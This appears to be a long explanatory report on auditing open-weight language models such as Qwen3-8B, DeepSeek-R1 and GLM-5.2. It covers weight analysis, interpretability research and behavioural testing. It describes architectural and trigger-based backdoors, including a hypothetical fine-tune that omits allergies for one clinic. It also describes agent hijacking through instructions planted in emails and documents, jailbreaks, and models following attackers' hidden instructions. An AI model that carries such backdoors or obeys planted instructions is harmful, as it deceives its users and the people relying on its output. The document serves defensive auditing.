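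A later analysis from Sionic AI, *solar vs glm*, corrected for this. The similarity between Solar and GLM fell to about 0.01, compared with about 1.0 for a model derived from GLM and 0.02 for an unrelated one. Ko also found that the two models' token embeddings had almost the same distribution, but he accepted that nearly identical designs and training code would produce that, as Asia Business Daily reported.

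### Tokens the model never learned

Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, using a smaller collection of text than the training data. A program goes through that collection and repeatedly merges common neighbouring pieces into new tokens. If a string is common in that collection but missing from the training data, the tokenizer has a token for it that the model never learned to use. A prompt containing such a token can make the model produce nonsense.

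Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, showed how to find these tokens from the weights. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Training keeps restoring the embeddings of tokens that appear in the data, while the embedding of a token that never appears only shrinks. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, give the formula:

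final length = starting length × (1 − η₁λ) × (1 − η₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

Here length means the overall size of a token's row of numbers, λ is the strength of the decay, and η₁ to η_T are the learning rates, which set how far training moves the weights at each of its T steps. OLMoE, an open-source model, used a λ of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.0004, so decay removed at most 0.004 percent of a row's length per step. Over all of training, that is enough to shrink an unused row to a few trillionths of its starting length.

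Liu and colleagues found 251 OLMoE tokens whose vectors had shrunk to almost zero length, 250 of them to between 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths. None of the 251 occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data, but that sample is less than 0.01% of the tokens OLMoE was trained on, so it doesn't rule out a rare appearance. The near-identical lengths are better evidence that the tokens were absent from training, because they are about what the formula predicts for absent tokens.

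Land and Bartolo tested their method on a related model, OLMo. They prompted it to repeat each token and counted a token as failed if the model gave it a probability below 1 percent. Of the 49,575 tokens they could test, 191 failed. The 993 tokens that looked most suspicious from the weights included 175 of those 191.

In most models, severely under-trained tokens made up between 0.1 and 1 percent of the vocabulary. Qwen1.5 32B, an ancestor of the Qwen3 family, had at least 2,450, or 1.6 percent. Land and Bartolo attribute this to how Qwen built its tokenizer: it took a large OpenAI tokenizer and added tens of thousands of tokens, including archaic Chinese characters. Qwen3 still uses Qwen's tokenizer, so an auditor should expect to find severely under-trained tokens in Qwen3-8B.

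Looking for near-zero rows fails if the developer didn't apply weight decay to the embeddings. It also fails if the model uses one table for input and output, because every training step then adjusts every row. Liu and colleagues found near-zero tokens that ordinary text can produce in 67 of 291 open repositories, but in none of the 101 with a shared table. For models with a shared table, Land and Bartolo look instead for rows that resemble those of tokens known to be unused.

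Liu and colleagues found near-zero rows for pieces of Telugu and Basque words in Nvidia's Nemotron models. When they trained one of these models further on Telugu text, about a fifth of the training steps lost their updates, with no error message. A company that plans to adapt a model to a new language can check for such rows in advance.

Unlearned tokens also give hints about a model's ancestry, since fine-tunes inherit them. Land and Bartolo found that one of Mistral's closed models could not repeat strings that Llama 2 models typically fail on. This fits a leak suggesting that Mistral built the model from Llama 2.

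### What gpt-oss suggests about OpenAI's data

OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025 but described the training data only broadly, as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an attempt to learn more about that data from the models' embeddings.

Some of the longest rows belonged to English words common in reasoning and code, such as "accordingly" and "settings". Among the rows for tokens in other scripts, many of the longest belonged to Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. The post's writer asked the gpt-oss models and GPT-5, a closed OpenAI model with the same tokenizer, to translate 50 of the Chinese tokens four times each. Every model recognised a few of the phrases, including one for watching explicit videos free, but no model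 recognised certain others in any attempt.

A correct translation is good evidence that the phrase was in the training data. A language model receives a token as a number, without its characters, so it has to learn the meaning from text. The length of the row is much weaker evidence, because the phrases that no model recognised also had long rows. A reader commented that many things affect the length, and that the reasoning about unused tokens depends on training details that OpenAI may not have published.

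The source of the phrases is less certain. The models did better on phrases that are more common on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a correlation of 0.448. GitHub hosts both spam pages and lists of words for filters to block, so OpenAI may have picked up the phrases there. But phrases that are common on GitHub are probably common elsewhere too. The writer used the weights to choose which tokens to ask about, and most of the evidence then came from the models' answers.

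### Additions that don't belong in the design

An attacker can put a backdoor in a model's architecture instead of its weights by adding a computational branch that does nothing until a trigger appears. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights of such a model and retrained it on clean data. The backdoor still worked 96.2 percent of the time, compared with under 2 percent for an ordinary backdoor in the weights. An auditor therefore needs to check a suspicious model's architecture even if the model has been retrained.

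The auditor checks the architecture by listing the operations in the code and comparing them with the published design. The Qwen Team's report describes the main parts of Qwen3's design, including an extra scaling step for queries and keys and the removal of some constants that Qwen2 added in the attention step. Qwen3-8B applies the same operations to every token, so code that checks for particular tokens doesn't belong there. Neither does a path that leads straight from the input to the output. This check is fairly easy for Qwen3-8B because the release contains no code of its own, so the auditor mainly has to confirm that the client has an unmodified copy of the Transformers library.

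The comparison has to cover the version that the client will run. Some companies convert models to another format for speed, and a compromised conversion tool could add a branch that is missing from the source code. Comparing the two versions with software is also safer than comparing them by eye. Childress and colleagues cite a study in which only 37 percent of professional reviewers noticed an added branch, but they warn that software can also miss additions that an attacker has disguised well.

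Scanners can also raise false alarms. Protect AI's scanner reported an architectural backdoor in a public model file, SoccerTwos.onnx. In one passage, Childress and colleagues describe the company's findings as confirmed, but elsewhere they write that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the suspicious branches. The second description is safer, given how often scanners raise false alarms about pickle files.

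### The same code with different behaviour

Suppose one company fine-tunes Qwen3-8B to summarise hospital letters, and another does the same but also trains it to leave out allergies whenever a letter mentions a certain clinic. Both models would run on the same few hundred lines of code, with the same configuration and tokenizer, and both would have 8,190,735,360 weights in the same 399 tables. An auditor could compare hashes and learn that both companies had changed the weights, but any fine-tune changes them.

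A model's configuration file doesn't list what the model knows, which groups it is biased against, which requests it refuses or how it reacts to particular words. Nothing in R1's configuration would have led CrowdStrike to try the word "Tibet", and nothing in Qwen3-8B's configuration points to the political feature that researchers have found inside the model. A model's knowledge and behavior depend on the values of its weights. An auditor can print every weight, but individual weights have no meaning by themselves.

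## Why the weights cannot be read like source code

Security engineers are used to files full of numbers. Most commercial software ships as machine code, which is meant only for a processor to read, but an analyst who distrusts a program can reverse engineer it. The chip maker's manual lists what each number does, for instance "add these two values" or "jump to this address if the result is zero". Decompilers turn these operations back into something close to source code, and the analyst works out what each part is for.

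Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes reverse engineering as the fallback for anyone using a program of doubtful origin, since analysts can fully describe what the program does. The security company says nobody is close to doing this for AI models, even when the weights are public.

A large program can take months to analyse, and analysts usually settle for narrower questions, such as whether it sends data to outside servers. They can often answer these by finding the few places in the code where that could happen. A model has no such places, so an auditor who wants to know whether it writes worse code for Tibetan customers has no obvious table of weights to inspect.

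Interpretability researchers study how models work inside, and early on they set out to reverse engineer them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues that compared this work to turning "complicated binaries into human-readable source code". Elhage and colleagues hoped it would explain known safety problems and perhaps reveal new ones in advance. So far, researchers have reverse engineered tiny networks and small parts of larger ones.

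### Where the comparison breaks down

Decompilers work because programmers organise programs into functions, loops and conditions, and compiling keeps much of that organisation even though it removes the comments and most of the names. Nobody organises a model's weights, because training sets them by moving each one slightly in whatever direction improves the predictions. Nothing in that process requires tasks to be kept apart or labelled. In an overview of research on the inner workings of language models, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the subject to biology because the mechanisms emerge without anyone programming them.

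A single behaviour also depends on a great many weights. A programmer can make an ordering system refuse orders above 1,000 euros with one line of code, and a reviewer can find that line. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills. An auditor therefore can't take out the part that refuses requests and inspect it separately, as they could with the safety filter that people sometimes imagine sits on top of a neutral core.

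A single part of a model can have several jobs. Researchers call each of the 64 positions in the feed-forward step of Karpathy's small model a neuron. Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons in each layer, or 442,368 in total. In the best-known example of a neuron with two jobs, one neuron in an early image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Weights can have several jobs too. A circuit is a group of connected parts that together perform one task, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains that the same weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each.

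A weight's effect also depends on the input, because the model multiplies the weight by an activation. A weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the next number when the activation is 2, and nothing when the activation is 0. The weight could make no difference on a million prompts and then change the answer to the next one. Ordinary programs have conditions too, but an analyst can read them in the code. In a model, whether a neuron activates depends on all the multiplications before it, which may involve billions of weights.

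Finally, there are too many weights for a person to read. At one per second, it would take about 260 years to read Qwen3-8B's and about 50,000 years to read DeepSeek V4-Pro's. A computer can read them all in minutes, but that doesn't show what they do together. In 2025, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits its tools revealed, even for prompts of only tens of words.

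### Storing three concepts in two numbers

For years, superposition has been the leading explanation for neurons that serve several functions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes it as the hypothesis that models represent more features (concepts) than they have dimensions (numbers to store them in).

Suppose part of a model has only two activations and has to keep track of three concepts: cats, cars and bread. Training could give each concept its own pattern:

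cats = (1, 0)  
cars = (−0.5, 0.87)  
bread = (−0.5, −0.87)

Plotted on graph paper, the three patterns are arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. When a text mentions several of the concepts, the model adds their patterns together. A later step scores each concept by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in the concept's pattern, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero. For a text about cats, the score for cats is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The score for cars is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which becomes 0.

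| Text mentions | Activations | Score for cats | Score for cars | Score for bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cars | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bread | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cats and cars | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one concept is present. When two are present, both scores fall by half, and when all three are present, the patterns cancel out and the model loses all three concepts. This is a worthwhile tradeoff if the concepts rarely appear together, as with most pairs of concepts in ordinary text.

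This arrangement is a problem for an auditor who looks at one activation at a time. The first activation is −0.5 for both cars and bread, so the auditor can't use it to distinguish them. The auditor also doesn't know the three patterns in advance. Turning all three arrows by the same angle would change the numbers but not any of the scores, so two models with different weights could behave identically.

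Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates how pairs of neurons could represent concepts: neurons 1 and 2 fire together for "cat", 1 and 3 for "chair", and 2 and 3 for "bread". The 12,288 neurons in one layer of Qwen3-8B could form about 75 million such pairs. If models do store concepts this way, an auditor has to find the combinations before reading anything, and researchers have built tools such as sparse autoencoders to do that.

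### A network that researchers did manage to read

The classic example of a fully understood network is a very small one that does one kind of addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it to add pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112, starting again from 0 on reaching 113, like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network had one layer, 512 neurons and, going by its published dimensions, about 226,000 weights. It trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right.

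Nobody told it how to add. The researchers found that it had learned to turn addition into rotation, in three steps.

1. The embedding table places each number on a circle. It stores the number n as cos(wn) and sin(wn), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes.
2. The attention step and the neurons combine the two positions using a formula from school trigonometry, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching formula for the sine. The result is the position of a + b.
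3. The output table gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1, its highest value, when c is the correct answer.

The network did this on five circles at once, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single circle would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, the correct answer to 100 + 20 scores 1 and the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total and the wrong answer 15 scores 1.4.

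The first clue was that the numbers in the network rose and fell in regular waves. Nanda and colleagues split the embedding table into waves of different frequencies, much as an engineer splits a sound into pitches, and found that all but six were negligible. The network's later steps used five of those six. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency.

The researchers then tested the explanation by replacing the activations of those 433 neurons with the values from the formula. The network's error, a measure of how little probability it gave the right answers, rose by only 3 percent, and its accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70 percent.

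Reading the weights also revealed progress that testing had missed. For thousands of rounds of training, the network did well on the pairs it had seen and badly on the rest, then improved quite suddenly at around round 10,000. The researchers could see the rotation method developing in the weights from about round 1,400, while the test scores stayed flat. Such a warning would help someone auditing a large model, but the researchers knew what to look for only because they had already worked out the finished network.

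It is also an unusually easy case, because the task has well-understood mathematics behind it and anyone who only wants to know how the network behaves can test all 12,769 inputs. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work, and it does not carry over directly to other networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that changing the training settings leads to different circuits for the same sum. Three years after the original paper, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) was still examining how such networks use the waves and why training produces them.

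### Training models to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make language models that would be easier to read. They trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In the models with the fewest connections, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. This left each neuron with only a few connections to follow.

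The team gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, an automatic procedure removed as many parts as it could while keeping the answers good. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the correct single or double quotation mark. The researchers could describe the whole circuit, which has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines which closing mark the model writes. When the researchers froze every part of the model outside the circuit at its average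 activation, the model still did the task almost perfectly. When they removed the circuit and kept the rest, it did badly.

A second circuit let the researchers predict a mistake. To decide whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two, the model averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. They were right, and the same trick worked on ordinary models of similar ability. Auditors want this kind of result from reading a model, because the explanation led to a failure that nobody had found by testing.

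Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits in this detail, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Readable models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary ones of similar ability. The researchers therefore think it is infeasible to build leading models this way, or to use their method to interpret existing ones completely. They also say that more capable models might do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

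Even the circuit for quotation marks isn't entirely separate. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model and use only nine of them for this task. The later *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

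An auditor usually receives an ordinary model, such as Qwen3-8B, in which nearly all the weights are in use. Gao and colleagues have begun to address this by training a readable model alongside an ordinary one, with a way to translate between their activations. Changing the readable model's signal for double quotation marks made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. Both models had only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

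### The dispute over single neurons

By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the leading research groups, had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to more immediate problems, as it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had been too pessimistic.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to establish the older view but now thinks that researchers misread the famous examples. The neuron for cats and cars apparently responded to a V shape that both share. He argues that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts started with one concept and expanded from there. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

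From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of Qwen3-8B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job. In 2023, researchers on a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons, even on its most generous measure. Models, tools, and the definition of success have all changed since then.

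Other researchers have found related results with different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that circuits made of neurons can be as compact as those made of the patterns that sparse autoencoders find. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using only a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is a fairly easy comparison, though, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have multiple unrelated functions.

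*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the model's output. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model activates for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It has two unrelated functions if judged by its inputs, but only one if judged by its output, which is to add the name "John". Part of the dispute is therefore about whether to count a neuron's functions by its inputs or its output.

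In experiments on where models store facts, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. An auditor could therefore read the individual pieces of a fact, even though it isn't stored in one place.

Several researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. Neel Nanda, who led the work on the addition network and is now at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture.

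Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. The most useful objection so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9 percent limit on added error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them.

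| Model family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Single neurons may still be readable despite these figures, and inneratom-ai plans to test that claim separately. But even if they are, a full account of one token in the largest Gemma model could involve 286,000 neurons, and an answer may run to hundreds of tokens.

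There is fairly good evidence that neurons are more readable than researchers believed, since teams at different organisations have reached similar conclusions. The 90 percent figure is much less certain. If the general finding holds, it will make auditing easier, because neurons are already part of the model and nobody has to train a second model to find readable units. AI agents could describe all 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, and the auditor could search the descriptions for a company's name or a political topic. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons also help auditors find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models.

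An auditor with a complete, accurate list of what each neuron represents would still not know how the model behaves. Suppose the list for DeepSeek-R1 included one neuron for Tibet and another for careless programming. Many harmless models could have both. The auditor would need to know whether activating the first makes the second more active, which depends on the rest of the prompt and on everything the model computes between the two neurons.

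Average error is also a poor guide to rare behaviour. If a backdoor responds to one prompt in a million, switching off the neurons behind it would barely change the average. An explanation could therefore account for nearly all of a model's predictions and still omit the backdoor an auditor was looking for.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to understand whole models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

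### How hard it is to find a circuit

Faster computers won't necessarily solve the problem. Testing whether one group of neurons can do a task by itself is quick, but finding the smallest group that can do it might mean testing an enormous number of them, unless there is a shortcut. Even the addition network, with only 512 neurons, has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible groups, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

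In a 2025 paper on the computational complexity of circuit discovery, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied whether shortcuts exist. They considered networks made only of feed-forward layers, which are simpler than language models, and precisely defined many versions of the task. Many of these were intractable, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the networks grow, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Looking only for small circuits, or accepting approximate answers, often doesn't help. But some more modest questions about circuits can be answered efficiently.

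These worst-case results show that any fast method would fail on some networks, but a network produced by ordinary training may be much easier to analyze. Gao and colleagues found small circuits without trying every combination, although they had no guarantee that these were the smallest. Ordinary software is even harder to analyze in the worst case, yet analysts reverse engineer real programs every day, even though mathematicians have proved that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop.

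The results matter more when a search finds nothing, because an auditor can't assume that a fast method would have found any suspicious circuit unless it comes with a proof that covers this kind of model. An attacker might also build one of the hard cases on purpose. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites Adolfi and colleagues, develops automatic searches with provable guarantees. An auditor who relies on one of these searches should check exactly what it guarantees and for which inputs.

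### What the training method leaves unexplained

Because the weights are hard to read, an auditor might hope to learn more from how the developer produced them. DeepSeek-R1 is a good test because DeepSeek submitted its account of the training to *Nature*, which published it in September 2025. Few AI companies have put a major model through peer review. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist and one of the reviewers, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand".

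In this method, the model makes several attempts at a maths or programming problem with a checkable answer, perhaps 15 in Kambhampati's example. A program gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. If all 15 are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for describing how it reached the answer before giving it. An early version mixed English and Chinese in these descriptions, so the company added a reward for sticking to one language.

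These rules specify which answers earn a reward but not how the model should find them. Every token in a successful attempt gets credit, including tokens in detours and dead ends. Kambhampati therefore doubts that the written reasoning shows the steps the model actually goes through. DeepSeek's researchers noticed that words such as "wait" became more common during training and took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. The increase could also occur if attempts containing those words happened to succeed more often.

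The model's starting point is uncertain too. DeepSeek began with V3 Base, which was already good at guessing the answers, and acknowledged that its training data might have included text written by OpenAI's models. Kambhampati added that a correct answer on a standard test doesn't show whether a model worked it out or remembered it. The addition network was much smaller, yet researchers who knew its task, data and training method still had to take it apart to learn how it added. Nobody has done that for R1, so an auditor who wants to know how it will respond to a client's prompts has to run them.

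## Testing the model's behaviour, and what testing misses

To test a downloaded model, an auditor chooses prompts, runs them through the model and grades the answers. The results depend on many small choices about the set-up, so the auditor should settle those first and write them down.

The US government's test of GLM-5.2 is a good procedure to copy. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the model's weights on 16 June 2026. A month later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

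### Setting up the test

The auditor first records the hashes of the weight files to identify the exact checkpoint, then decides where to run it. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's online service. It warned that tests of that service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 behaved differently when tested. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to eight systems, including R1 on DeepSeek's own service and R1 hosted by Amazon. They converted each answer into a row of numbers that reflects its content and measured how far each system's answers were from the other systems'. They also had a language model score the answers for evasion and slanted framing. On both measures, DeepSeek's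 own copy differed clearly from the other systems, while Amazon's did not. On 100 sensitive questions about the United States, the two copies were almost indistinguishable.

The experiment doesn't reveal the cause. DeepSeek might have added a filter, given the model different standing instructions or served a different checkpoint. Whatever the cause, a client can learn little about the public weights by testing DeepSeek's service. The result also doesn't show that those weights are free of political influence, because CrowdStrike ran them directly and still got refusals when it asked for code for Falun Gong.

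Many users compress a model's weights from two bytes each to one, which rounds every weight slightly and can change the model's answers. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a one-byte number format called FP8 because Z.ai seemed to use that format for its own customers. An auditor with a particular client should test the format that client will run.

The auditor also has to set the chat template, the temperature, the maximum answer length and the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's request. CAISI followed the developer's recommendations. For mathematics it also used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without this prompt, GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. That is more than the gap between GLM-5.2 and any of the four rivals in CAISI's summary of the maths tests, so an auditor who left out the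 prompt could have ranked the models wrongly.

To check for mistakes in its set-up, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, one on graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and one from a mathematics competition (AIME 2026), and reproduced Z.ai's results. Any auditor can do this check, which takes little effort and would expose a badly wrong template or a damaged download, but not small errors. CAISI's science score of 91.4 percent has a standard error of 2 points, so a loss of two or three points could pass unnoticed. Short exam questions also wouldn't reveal a fault that affected only long conversations or only tool use.

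### What CAISI measured in GLM-5.2

CAISI reported on the model's general capabilities, its skill at cyberattacks, its resistance to hijacking and its safeguards. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. These are some of the scores, in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
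|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Fixing reported problems in public code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Building attacks on known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | not given | 38.1 | 40.7 |

Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench, CAISI found it well behind even the older Opus 4.6. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so Z.ai couldn't have trained on the questions, even by accident. GLM-5.2 soon lost its lead among open models to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored 32 percent on ExploitBench in a later CAISI test.

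The security tests cover agents, models that use tools such as an email program to carry out tasks. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. CAISI built a simulated office, planted instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and checked whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. It tried 31 publicly known attacks, used a practice set to pick the most effective one for each model and situation, then tested that attack on new cases. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

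CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this than the other open models, but fewer than the closed American ones. The perfect score covered only 31 publicly available attacks, so an auditor who had stopped there would have overestimated the model's resistance to attack.

The safeguard results also changed with the wording of the requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get past refusals. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building attacks without any stated bad intent. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

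CAISI tested the closed models with their developers' filters and GLM-5.2 without any, since a company that hosts GLM-5.2 gets no filters with it. The test therefore compares products as people use them, and the models may differ less in the refusals that come from their weights alone. CAISI also calls its misuse results a lower bound, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

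The assessment did not involve reading GLM-5.2's code, inspecting its weights or searching for hidden triggers, so a client cannot use it to determine whether someone has planted a backdoor in the model.

### Combining scores and choosing questions

CAISI combines its results into a single figure for each model with a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that

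chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro put that model at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given question are about 14 times as high.

This helps buyers compare models, but like any average, it is a poor guide to rare or hidden behaviour. The formula rests on the assumption that a model fails because questions are hard, but a backdoored model could fail on an easy question that contains the trigger.

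The choice of questions matters even for ordinary capabilities. On the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, which included private ones, it performed like GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. DeepSeek may have trained on material that resembled the public questions, or it may have chosen to report its better results.

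The language of a test can matter as much as its subject. When CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking about topics on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official position, the model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. An auditor who tested only in English would have called the model relatively uncensored. That would have been fair for English-speaking users, but a bank with customers in Taiwan would have learned very little about how the model answers in Chinese.

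### The DeepSeek report and the backdoor rumours

In its first big report on Chinese models, in September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions as agents running on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

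Some readers took this as proof that DeepSeek's weights were compromised or that China was spying through them. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objected that the report contains no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data. He makes "uncensored" models and has a stake in the argument, but on this point he is right. A model that obeys a stranger's instructions in an email is badly defended, whatever its developer's intentions. But CAISI's tests weren't designed to find a planted backdoor, so the report can't be used to rule one out.

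Hartford's other complaints are weaker. He wrote that CAISI hadn't compared DeepSeek with other open models, but OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was one of the four American models. He called the private tests unscientific because outsiders can't reproduce them. That is a real drawback, but V4 Pro's results show what auditors lose if they rely on public tests alone. He also invited readers to run the weights at home with a network monitor and see that no data leaves the machine. This is a sensible check on the inference software, but it can't detect a model that writes insecure code.

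### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's researchers looked for that kind of flaw. Their 50 coding tasks covered ten security categories, such as databases and cryptography. The basic system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. The researchers varied this sentence by adding an organisation, a place or group, or both, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Combining the 121 versions with the 50 tasks gave 6,050 prompts, and the researchers ran each one five times, for a total of 30,250 runs per model.

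The language model that graded the code scored it from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). Its 91 percent accuracy was measured on only 85 answers that a person also scored, so the true figure could be from about 82 to 95 percent.

A grader can make errors without undermining the comparison. If it is wrong equally often about good and bad code, its errors make the two groups look more alike than they are. But the comparison can mislead if the grader reacts to the trigger itself, for instance by rating a program lower when its comments mention Tibet. An auditor can guard against this by removing such words before grading.

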